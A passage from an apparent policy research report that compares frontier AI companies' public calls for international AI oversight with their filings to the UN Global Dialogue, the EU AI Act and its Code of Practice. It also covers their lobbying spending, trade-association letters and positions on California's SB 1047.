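In its filing, Microsoft asked for a global framework that would connect national rules, so that countries would accept one another's safety certificates for AI systems. This request is classed as step 2 and as "repeated", because it matches the mutual recognition that Brad Smith proposed in June 2023. Microsoft did not request an agency in the filing, but Smith had not asked for one either.

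The idea is missing from press summaries of Microsoft's 2025 response to the White House. The company may have thought it better suited to the UN, but the two filings were also more than a year apart, with a change of US president in between.

Microsoft asked for more on cyberattacks than on AI. It wanted all states to commit not to undermine critical infrastructure, to treat cloud services as part of that infrastructure, and to cooperate on identifying which governments were behind attacks. These requests would restrain states and protect Microsoft's cloud business, whereas strong international rules on AI would restrain Microsoft. Commercial interest may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that the UN already had norms on cyberattacks to build on but very little on AI.

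Microsoft was unusually active at the UN. It answered a consultation on the Global Digital Compact in 2023, and Sharrock, its vice president for UN affairs, claimed in *Microsoft at the 79th session of United Nations General Assembly* that Microsoft was the only private company to have given its views at every opportunity during the compact's preparation. He called the advisory body's final report "just a stage in the journey" and supported a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks, but did not comment on the decision about an agency.

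### The Global Dialogue's 1,500 submissions

The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Global Dialogue met in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. IT-Online reports that more than 500 submissions called for the process to continue after July.

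The governments' choice is understandable, because most countries have no frontier developer to regulate and many lack the computing power and skills to use AI well. That choice meant that a company proposing international inspectors would not have been addressing most governments' first concern.

The other groups' preference for safety is weaker evidence of support for oversight than it seems. The theme on the form was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which could be chosen both by people who want inspectors and by people who want companies to follow their own best practices. The published rankings also don't show whether businesses were among the groups that put safety first.

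### No known filings from five companies

Searches found no submissions to the Dialogue from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta. The companies may have sent none, or their submissions may be hard to find. Respondents used a UN portal and did not have to publish copies themselves, so only a check of the UN's full collection could show which is true.

In remarks to a UN consultation on March 18, CCIA (2026), an industry lobby, asked for all inputs to be published. Participants at a meeting in Geneva after the Dialogue also wanted more openness about how inputs and the agenda take shape, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

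Without a filing, there is no way to judge whether any of the five companies repeated, weakened or omitted its executives' public proposals in writing here. Even proof that a company had filed nothing would show only that it had skipped this forum.

OpenAI's leaders called for a global body both before and after the UN's April 30 deadline. Altman did so in his New Delhi speech in February. On May 13, Chris Lehane, who had signed both of OpenAI's filings to the White House, told reporters that the company would support a global AI body that the US would lead and China would join, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Lehane's statement is a step 3 because the reported remarks don't mention inspectors.

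OpenAI may have thought the Dialogue a poor place for this idea, because all 193 UN members have an equal seat there and Lehane wanted the US in charge. But Altman was willing to ask the UN Security Council for international standards in September, and a short written answer in April would have required very little of OpenAI.

Several of the companies were involved with the UN that summer through their staff. Brad Smith, Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika joined the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of about 44 executives, heads of state and UN officials. It first met on July 8, the day after the Dialogue ended, and made the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also sit on the UN's new scientific panel, but they serve in a personal capacity. None of these roles requires a company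 to state in writing what oversight it would accept.

### CCIA's eleven answers

The trade association CCIA published its submission to the Dialogue, which describes in detail what one part of the technology industry wanted. The submission is the association's own filing, not its members', and it does not name them. Google and Meta have belonged to CCIA in recent years, but it is unclear which frontier AI companies were members in April 2026 or whether any of them helped with the text.

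| Question | CCIA's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What would make the first Dialogue a success? | Industry takes part on an equal footing with governments; the chairs publish collections of best practices |
| 2. Which themes are your priorities? | Safety, capacity-building, interoperability, and social and economic effects; not human rights, human oversight or open-source AI |
| 3. Why? | Conflicting national rules raise costs; people adopt AI that they trust |
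| 4. What is missing from the themes? | The adoption of AI |
| 5. How do gaps in governance affect you? | Rules on data, local computing, source code and copyright hold companies back |
| 6. How can the Dialogue advance international cooperation? | It can share evidence and promote national rules based on international standards |
| 7. What should it build on? | Work at the UN, the OECD and the G7, and existing UN-linked forums |
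| 8. What format should it have? | All groups help set the agenda, and smaller discussions focus on solutions |
| 9. Whose voices are missing? | Small and medium-sized businesses, and industry more broadly |
| 10. How can discussion be livelier? | Workshops, case studies and contact between sessions |
| 11. Which policies work well? | Free flow of data, protection of source code, and stricter rules only for riskier uses |

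The sixth answer, to Question 13 on the UN's full form, matters most for international oversight. CCIA wanted countries to write their own AI rules, based on standards from "market-driven bodies" such as the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations. That committee produced ISO 42001, the AI management standard that Google recommended to the White House. The submission scores a 2 because companies would adopt the standards voluntarily.

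CCIA said the Dialogue should coordinate existing efforts "without seeking to establish binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes". In March, it had also argued against "centralized governance frameworks" and against a text that governments would agree by consensus. OpenAI took a milder position in 2025, when it asked Washington to guard against "burdensome" international regulation.

CCIA objected only to binding rules that came out of the Dialogue, partly because they might duplicate work elsewhere. But none of the forums it preferred can inspect an AI developer, and governments would have to negotiate a binding international agency somewhere. The result for binding oversight through the UN is therefore "opposed", and it applies only to CCIA.

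The request not to duplicate existing forums disadvantages poorer countries. The advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's and the G7's, and found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, were party to none. CCIA also named the UN's Internet Governance Forum and the AI for Good summit, where more countries take part, but these are places for discussion.

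Much of the submission is about trade. CCIA objected to limits on moving data across borders, requirements to use local data centers and forced disclosure of source code. It also called mandatory payments for training on public data "economically distortive" and "administratively unworkable", even though it had told the UN six weeks earlier that the Dialogue should avoid intellectual property because other forums were better suited to it.

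The submission also shows signs of haste. In its first answer, CCIA writes that "avoiding overly prescriptive regulatory approaches can create unintended barriers", which must be the opposite of what it meant.

USCIB also commented on the Dialogue. Its summary of those comments, USCIB (2026), is similar in tone and emphasizes shared best practices, capacity-building and room for innovation.

The form had space for bolder requests. On what would make the Dialogue a success, the Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for agreed definitions of "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI too dangerous to human rights or democracy to accept. Governments could then use the definitions in their own laws. This request also scores a 2, because the definitions would be common standards and would not bind anyone by themselves. But it demands much more than CCIA's request,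 since governments would have to agree on what to forbid. The alliance made its request in one short paragraph, so the 300-word limit hardly explains why a company would leave out a request for an agency.

### What the co-chairs reported

More than 3,000 people attended the Geneva meeting, with delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs had earlier reported 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, which may have been a preliminary count.

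The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

1. AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build real capacity.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so they need investment and cooperation.
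3. Governments and companies must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and especially protect children.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, so countries should cooperate more and make existing initiatives fit together, with the UN as a place to meet.

This scores a 1. The co-chairs saw value in meeting and sharing knowledge, but the four points include no call for common safety tests, a permanent coordinating office or inspectors. Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for common standards in September, and their requests, though modest, went further than any of these points.

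The outcome was close to what CCIA had asked for. The chairs wrote a summary, governments negotiated no text, and the fourth point includes two of CCIA's favorite themes, interoperability and respect for existing initiatives. This is poor evidence of CCIA's influence, however, because the General Assembly had set up the Dialogue for discussion. The US government was also unenthusiastic about anything stronger. Its speaker, a White House adviser, talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

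The co-chairs emphasized human rights, which CCIA had not chosen as a priority. They also meant something different by capacity. CCIA wanted to remove barriers so that people in developing countries could use AI services, including those its members sell. The co-chairs wanted countries to be able to develop and govern AI themselves, and wrote of building "capacity, not access alone". A country that followed this advice might well require local data centers, a requirement CCIA opposed.

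| Text | Date | Strongest international measure | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's comments on the Pact for the Future | Around the end of 2023 | Safety certificates that other countries accept | 2 |
| UN AI Advisory Body's final report | September 2024 | A coordinating AI office at the UN | 3 |
| CCIA's submission to the Dialogue | April 30, 2026 | Voluntary international standards | 2 |
| Global South Alliance's submission to the Dialogue | April 30, 2026 | Agreed definitions of red lines | 2 |
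| Submissions to the Dialogue from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta | – | None found | No verdict |
| Co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue | 2026 | Cooperation, with the UN as a place to meet | 1 |

The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that the Dialogue had no mandate to meet after that session.

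## EU consultations, the AI Act and the Code of Practice

Companies have more at stake in what they tell the European Union than in what they tell the White House or the UN, because EU rules bind them. The EU AI Act became law in 2024. It applies to any company that puts AI on the European market, wherever the company is based, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand information about a general-purpose model, get access to it or have it recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

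This makes the EU the hardest test of a company's support for oversight. A company that recommends audits to the EU may soon have to pay for them, while recommending them to the UN's Global Dialogue carries very little risk because the Dialogue cannot order any.

### What opposition to an EU law can show

The AI Act does not create the kind of body that Altman and Hassabis proposed. It is international in that it stands above 27 national governments, and the AI Office's access to models would be step 4 on the oversight scale if only powers counted. But neither the United States nor China is a member of the EU. Like an American law, the Act does not cover models that foreign laboratories keep off its market, and it cannot restrain foreign governments. An executive can therefore want a world agency and think the AI Act is a bad law without contradiction.

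The EU consultations on the AI Act include no questions about a world agency. They are more useful for checking whether a company accepts the kind of oversight its executives recommend in general, such as outside testing, audits and incident reports, when it comes from a regulator with real powers.

Some objections to EU law are better evidence than others of how a company would respond to international oversight. A company can object to the EU's copyright rules and still welcome international inspectors, who would have no interest in its copyright policy. But inspectors would need to see confidential records and might delay a release. A company that opposes such access or delays under EU law would probably oppose them from an international agency too.

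### OpenAI's white paper of 2022

In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. They worried that the draft AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a label that brings strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September, OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper to officials at the Commission and at the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. Time magazine published the white paper the following June with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). Altman had just spent a month touring world capitals and calling for global AI regulation.

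OpenAI began by applauding the EU and said that society needed "oversight and governance of AI beyond industry alone". Its four main requests were all about how far the Act should reach:

| Subject | What OpenAI wanted | The law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems | No high-risk label if the developer prohibits high-risk uses, regularly assesses misuse and takes reasonable steps against it | High-risk status depends mainly on use, but general-purpose models have separate duties |
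| Realistic text, audio and video | No high-risk label; rely on the duty to disclose artificial content | As OpenAI wanted |
| Safety updates | No new official assessment unless the update is likely to cause harm | No general exemption, though changes planned in the first assessment don't need a new one |
| Education and employment | High-risk label only for systems that materially affect someone's opportunities | An exemption for systems that don't materially influence decisions |

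Under the draft, a developer that banned high-risk uses would lose its exemption if it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI made a good argument that developers could then protect themselves by not looking for misuse. But its solution left each developer to assess itself. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Time that the paper amounted to "trust us to self-regulate".

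That is right about the exemption but too harsh about the rest of the paper. OpenAI agreed that systems that decide who gets a job should be classed as high-risk. It objected only to including software that helps someone write a job advertisement. It also wanted officials to be able to add new high-risk uses to the list quickly and remove uses that proved safe.

Perrigo reported that several of OpenAI's amendments reached the "final text" of the law, by which he meant the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, before it negotiated with national governments. The final law, adopted in 2024, contains most of what OpenAI requested. It also includes new duties for general-purpose models that apply however customers use them, which OpenAI had not requested in the white paper. A spokesperson told Time that OpenAI supported putting "foundation models", as the Parliament called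 them, in a separate category.

OpenAI's influence is hard to isolate because others made the same argument. Microsoft and Google also wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that use AI for something risky, rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. The US government took the same position, arguing that risk-management duties for every general-purpose developer would be "very burdensome", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

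The contrast between the white paper and Altman's speeches is also weaker than Time's headline suggests. Altman asked the Senate for licenses and independent audits for the most capable models in May 2023, eight months after the paper. By then GPT-3, the paper's main example, was well below that level. He was also open about his dislike of the AI Act, telling reporters in London that same month that he had "a lot" of criticisms. He said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, but soon took back the threat.

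OpenAI replied to Time that policymakers had requested the paper, that it had commented on the draft as it stood in 2022, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The point about timing is fair, but OpenAI did not explain why it thought self-assessment was enough for general-purpose systems in 2022, or say whether it had told European officials about any change of mind by the time Altman was asking for audits.

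### What the Code's safety chapter requires

The AI Act describes the duties for general-purpose models only in broad terms, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other groups, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final version of July 10, 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

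The safety chapter is only for developers whose models may pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a level that frontier models first passed around 2023. A developer that signs the chapter makes these main commitments:

1. It writes a framework that explains how it will find, measure and limit severe risks, and sends the framework to the AI Office.
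2. It assesses at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people.
3. It decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, and goes ahead with a model only if the risk is below that level.
4. It has independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.
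5. It protects the model from theft.
6. It gives the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.
7. It reports serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted and within 15 days in less urgent cases.

Many of these measures resemble what executives have asked for in public. Altman called for independent audits in 2023, and the testing law that Amodei proposed in June 2026 covers three of the four dangers the Code covers. The Code is milder because developers set their own limits on acceptable risk and the AI Office does not have to approve a model before release, whereas the American regulator Amodei proposed would.

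### What a signature means

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, four of the six frontier AI companies, are among the 21 organizations that signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the Code.

The Act's duties apply to all six companies, whether or not they sign the Code. A signatory can show that it complies by following the Code, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that does not sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

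A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company wants binding oversight. It mainly shows that the company expected the Code to be easier than the alternative. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership on testing. By August it had signed a detailed safety code in Europe, where a law already required it to manage these risks. For the same reason, Meta's refusal to sign does not prove that it rejects all oversight, and refusing did not exempt it from the law. The refusal shows that signing was optional in practice, although the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

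### What the companies said about the Code

In July 2025, OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it would sign the code if the AI Board, a group of national representatives, approved the then-current version. The announcement was largely about business. OpenAI complained that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe, and launched a campaign for data centers, school programs and government partnerships. It wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups and small businesses, and did not criticize any particular safety measure.

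Anthropic was the most enthusiastic about the safety chapter. It approved of "mandatory Safety and Security Frameworks" and noted that they built on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The chapter therefore required less change at Anthropic than at a company without such a policy. Anthropic mainly asked for flexibility, because developers were still learning how to assess the risks. It also suggested that "third-party organizations" such as the Frontier Model Forum play a large role in setting evaluation standards. Anthropic founded the Forum with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it is only loosely a third party.

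Google signed with the most serious reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it warned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Only the last two bear on international oversight, because an inspector who cannot see confidential information or delay anything would be little use. Google had also complained to the White House in March about foreign disclosure rules, so it was telling both governments the same thing.

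Brad Smith told Reuters in July that Microsoft would probably sign the Code of Practice, but that "we need to read the documents", according to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry.

xAI's partial signature is harder to interpret. The company accepted the chapter on severe risks and will have to prove in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. A company that merely wanted to avoid safety duties would have done the reverse. On the other hand, the safety chapter leaves each company to choose its own risk limits, while the other two chapters cover training data and technical documentation, which developers often want to keep private.

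Meta refused outright to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", Euronews reported. He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He did not name specific measures in that statement, so it is unclear how much of his objection was about safety.

Among the signatories, Google confirms that it submitted comments while the experts were writing the Code, and OpenAI says that it contributed, but neither company's comments on the drafts have been found. Google said that the final version was closer to Europe's "innovation and economic goals" than the first one. This suggests that the experts made concessions Google liked, but it doesn't show that Google brought them about or that they weakened the safety chapter.

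### Meta's request to stop the clock

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify and delay parts of EU digital law. The Cyprus Mail (2025), under a headline about pushback from big technology companies, reported that the package would postpone rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness, from August 2026 to December 2027. The proposal would also make it easier to train AI on Europeans' personal data.

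Meta asked for much more in its *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), which reached Estonia's justice ministry on December 18. It is the only filing on the Omnibus found for this comparison from any of the six companies. National governments negotiate the final text, and none of Meta's main requests is specific to Estonia, so other governments may have received the same paper.

Meta's first recommendation was to "stop the clock for the whole AI Act", including the rules for general-purpose models, which had already applied for four months. Meta wanted to delay the duties for high-risk systems, and the fines for developers of general-purpose models, until August 2, 2028. It argued that the Commission's staggered delays created uncertainty and that a full pause would leave time to review the Act. It also wanted the AI Office to have a legal duty to promote innovation and economic growth, and to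 publish an annual report with measurements of its progress.

Meta objected to one concession, which would have given somewhat larger businesses the more lenient treatment on penalties that small businesses get. "Risk is inherent in the system, not in the size of its developer," it wrote. The principle is sound, and it also suits Meta's interests as a very large developer.

More surprisingly, Meta asked for a stronger AI Office. It supported the Commission's plan to make the office the sole supervisor of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and wanted the office to supervise the platforms' internal AI tools too. Meta wanted one regulator instead of many, and had just asked for a delay to most of the rules that this regulator would enforce. It would therefore be very misleading to grade the request as step 4 on the oversight scale (inspection by a body above the national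 level), even though it literally fits that description.

The request is still relevant to international oversight. Meta complained that more than 40 authorities enforce Europe's data protection law and interpret it differently. Google made a similar argument in its "test once, run everywhere" proposal to the White House. Companies have a commercial reason to support an international body if it would replace differing national rules, but much less reason if it would add to them.

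OpenAI's comments on the delays were friendlier to the Commission. In a policy paper for Europe, OpenAI (2026) welcomed the "steps to ease compliance timelines for local players", although the delay for high-risk systems helps American companies too. It asked for continued simplification and noted that it was the first US developer to sign the Code. According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*, OpenAI had used stronger language in an earlier report, warning that "a house divided against itself cannot stand" if Europe encouraged AI in some areas and hindered it in others. PYMNTS also cites Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who argued that weaker rules would strengthen American technology giants more than Europe's own industry.

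### What the EU changed, and what it now enforces

The AI part of the Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes as later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new prohibited uses, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. The list does not include a pause for general-purpose models.

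| Subject | Commission's proposal | Meta's request | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Staggered delays, with many duties moved to December 2027 | One date, August 2, 2028 | Deadlines in 2027 and 2028 |
| General-purpose models | No general pause | Pause the rules; no fines until August 2, 2028 | No pause reported |
| Marking AI-generated content | Existing systems have until February 2, 2027 | All systems have until February 2, 2028, for all transparency duties | December 2, 2026 |
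| AI Office | Sole supervisor of many AI systems | Support, with internal tools added | Larger role, with exceptions |

Lawmakers shortened the extra time for marking AI-generated content, the opposite of what Meta wanted, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The AI Office did become the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains. National authorities kept some areas, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions. The Commission had already proposed this role, so Meta's support probably made little difference.

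Some of the questions OpenAI raised in 2022 are still open. When the final Omnibus came out, the Commission was consulting on draft guidelines about which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss (2026). Companies may get further chances to seek changes to the Act. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Omnibus is only the first stage of a longer simplification program, and the Commission has since consulted on a wider "fitness check" of EU digital law.

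On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models released since August 2025. Older models have until August 2027 to comply. No enforcement action against a frontier AI company under these powers has become public in the first four months. Nobody can tell how firmly the signatories will keep to the Code until the office demands changes that a company does not want to make.

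Two days before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described a "Frontier Governance Framework" that explains how the company's safety practices fit the Code. In it, OpenAI also asks for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". The page mentions OpenAI's work with the American and British testing institutes but not the US-led forum that Altman had proposed that same month. The omission is minor, because the page was about compliance with European law.

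### Public statements beside EU documents

A signature on the Code counts as a formal filing because the company sends a signed form to the Commission. But the company is responding to someone else's proposal, so for signatures the table below records whether the company accepted the kind of oversight its executive had described, or did what its leaders had said it would do.

| Company | Public statement | EU document | Result |
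|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, May 2023: licenses, safety standards and independent audits | White paper, September 2022 | No verdict; the paper came first |
| OpenAI | Company announcement, July 2025: it will sign if the AI Board approves the Code | Signature on the whole Code | Repeated |
| Anthropic | Amodei, March 2025: government testing of models | Signature on the whole Code | Repeated |
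| Google | Hassabis, February 2025: an IAEA-like body to monitor unsafe projects | Signature on the whole Code, with published reservations | Weakened |
| Microsoft | Smith, July 2025: it will probably sign | Signature on the whole Code | Repeated |
| xAI | Musk, November 2023: a "third-party referee" for leading companies | Signature on the safety chapter | Repeated |
| Meta | Kaplan, July 2025: Europe is on the wrong path | Omnibus paper, December 2025 | Repeated |

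The results for OpenAI in 2025 and for Microsoft are the least informative because both companies had said only that they expected to sign. Anthropic's result is more informative because Amodei had called for government tests of American models, and his company then accepted testing duties from a foreign regulator without much complaint. Musk's views could have changed in the 21 months between his statement and xAI's signing, but an AI Office that receives safety reports and can intervene is quite close to the referee he described.

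Google's result is the most debatable. In signing the Code of Practice, it accepted monitoring by a regional regulator, which serves part of the purpose of the body Hassabis wanted. Its blog post also objected to exposing trade secrets and slowing approvals, and Hassabis had attached no such conditions to his proposal. A grader who considered only the signature could not use those objections to call the result weakened, though the EU's monitoring would still cover much less than Hassabis's proposal.

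Meta consistently opposed the EU's rules. Kaplan criticized them in public, and Meta then used a filing to ask a government to suspend them.

When Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for incident reporting in September 2026, the Code had already required their companies to report serious incidents in Europe for more than a year. Their request is more credible because they had already accepted this duty from a regulator with the power to fine them. But a global system would add little work for their own companies, and would mostly impose new work on competitors that do not sell in Europe.

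## Lobbying reports, trade associations and campaign spending

Much of what frontier AI companies argue to governments is unpublished. They send lobbyists to meetings and pay dues to trade associations, which write to agencies under the associations' names. Some companies and executives also give money to political groups. Records of these activities mostly show how much was spent and on which subjects. The companies' responses to state bills are more informative, because they have had to tell lawmakers whether they would accept particular binding duties.

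### How much the companies spend

Companies do not have to state their positions in US lobbying reports or in the EU's Transparency Register. The EU register gives their costs as annual estimates, usually in ranges. Companies file the US reports every quarter, so these are the better guide to recent changes.

Four years ago, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had no federal lobbyists, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, those three companies, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft together had 324 lobbyists. Bloomberg Government found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

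Federal lobbying spending, in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet | 13.10 | 4.1 | 5.3 | – |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | 2.6 | About 3 | – |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 | – |
| OpenAI | – | 1.0 | 1.2 | – |
| X, a sister company of xAI | – | 0.19 | 0.19 | – |

The 2025 figures for the three largest spenders come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a DeepLearning.AI article that cites Bloomberg. Anthropic's 2025 total and Meta's second-quarter figure come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The first-quarter figures come from Tech Oversight, a campaign group, and the other second-quarter figures come from Issue One. Meta's latest figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

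Counts of lobbying spending for the same quarter sometimes differ. Axios put Google's second-quarter total at $3.57 million, well below Issue One's figure for Alphabet, perhaps because Issue One included more of the parent company's reports.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in total in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. Its percentages show the trend, but its totals aren't comparable with Issue One's.

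These sums do not indicate a company's views on international oversight. Of the five large companies in the table, OpenAI spent the least and Meta the most, yet OpenAI's chief executive has made some of the most ambitious proposals for such oversight and Meta's has made none.

### The issues they list

Axios described the subjects of three companies' reports for the second quarter of 2026:

- Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, military procurement, AI in health care and funding for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission.
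- OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy.
- Meta lobbied on children's safety online, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure.

The subjects Axios listed do not include an international AI agreement, but this is weak evidence that the companies are indifferent to one. Axios gave only a selection, and "AI safety standards" could include standards that several countries share. A company that pressed officials to negotiate an AI treaty would be lobbying on US policy and would have to disclose the subject, so an entry that named a treaty would be good evidence of interest, even if it did not give the company's position.

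Antitrust is the subject closest to Amodei's September plan. Competitors who agree to slow production risk breaking American competition law, and a joint slowdown of AI development might count as such an agreement. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration suspected them of trying to keep rivals out.

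The request is evidence that companies repeated some of the ideas from the September speeches in private meetings with officials. It still scores 0 on the oversight scale, because an American exemption would only permit companies to coordinate. It would not involve foreign governments or require any company to slow down.

### What the associations asked for in 2025

Associations also answered the White House's 2025 request for ideas for the AI Action Plan. The most relevant is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that develops safety practices with its member companies. Its *FMF Response* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, a list that includes every frontier AI company except xAI.

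The Forum wanted the US to lead on international AI standards and "foster global alignment on security and governance practices". It also wanted closer coordination with foreign offices that evaluate advanced AI, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Those requests score a 2. Of the companies' own filings to the White House, only Google's contained a comparable request about the safety of AI models.

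The other three associations represent much broader groups of companies:

- TechNet is a network of technology executives. On March 11, TechNet (2025) asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards exist. It also proposed that companies share information and access with the government in exchange for federal rules that override restrictive state ones.
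- BSA represents makers of business software. BSA (2025) asked the administration to promote "global interoperability on policy approaches" and international standards that fit American priorities. This is a 2.
- Business Roundtable has more than 200 chief executives as members, from nearly every sector. Business Roundtable wanted a federal AI law with "strong preemption", voluntary standards and strong American engagement in international standards and regulatory bodies. A generous grader would give this a 2. A strict one would give it a 0, as for OpenAI's October filing, because it names no standard that countries should share.

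Business Roundtable also wanted any regulation to deal with "real-world threats rather than conjectural harm". That principle would be hard to reconcile with an agency like the one Altman proposed in 2023, which was meant to be ready before superintelligence existed.

### When a member answers for its association

A trade association's letter can be evidence of what a member company wants, though it is not the company's own filing. The evidence is strongest when the company signs or publicly endorses the letter, or asks for the same thing itself.

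OpenAI, a TechNet member in recent years, sent the White House its own proposal two days after TechNet did. It offered nearly the same bargain, voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state laws. TechNet complained of state regulations that "bog down innovation", and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) quotes OpenAI warning of laws "bogging down innovation". It is fair to hold OpenAI to this position only because OpenAI took it in its own name. TechNet was slightly more open to regulation, since it accepted "narrowly tailored requirements" for frontier models.

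An association's size also affects how much its letter shows about each member. The Frontier Model Forum is unlikely to have filed its letter if several of its six members objected, so the letter probably shows what all of them could tolerate. The letter from Business Roundtable, a larger group, shows much less about any one member and doesn't name the members. Google and Meta have also belonged to TechNet in recent years, and Microsoft and OpenAI to BSA, but membership alone does not show that a company helped to write a letter or agreed with it.

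A company's own statement is better evidence of its position than its trade association's. Meta's filing, for example, was mostly about protecting open models, so the Forum's request for closer work among national AI institutes is weak evidence that Meta wants it.

### California's two bills

A company's response to state bills shows whether it will accept binding rules. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of very expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm, submit to outside audits and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued developers that broke the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

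OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for federal licenses and independent audits, so the letter was consistent with wanting binding federal rules. That interpretation became less plausible in March 2025, when OpenAI asked the federal government for a purely voluntary arrangement.

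In July 2024, Anthropic asked for substantial amendments to SB 1047 and withheld its support pending those changes. After Wiener made many of them, Anthropic told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It neither opposed nor endorsed the amended bill. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) omits this shift, saying only that the company publicly opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53.

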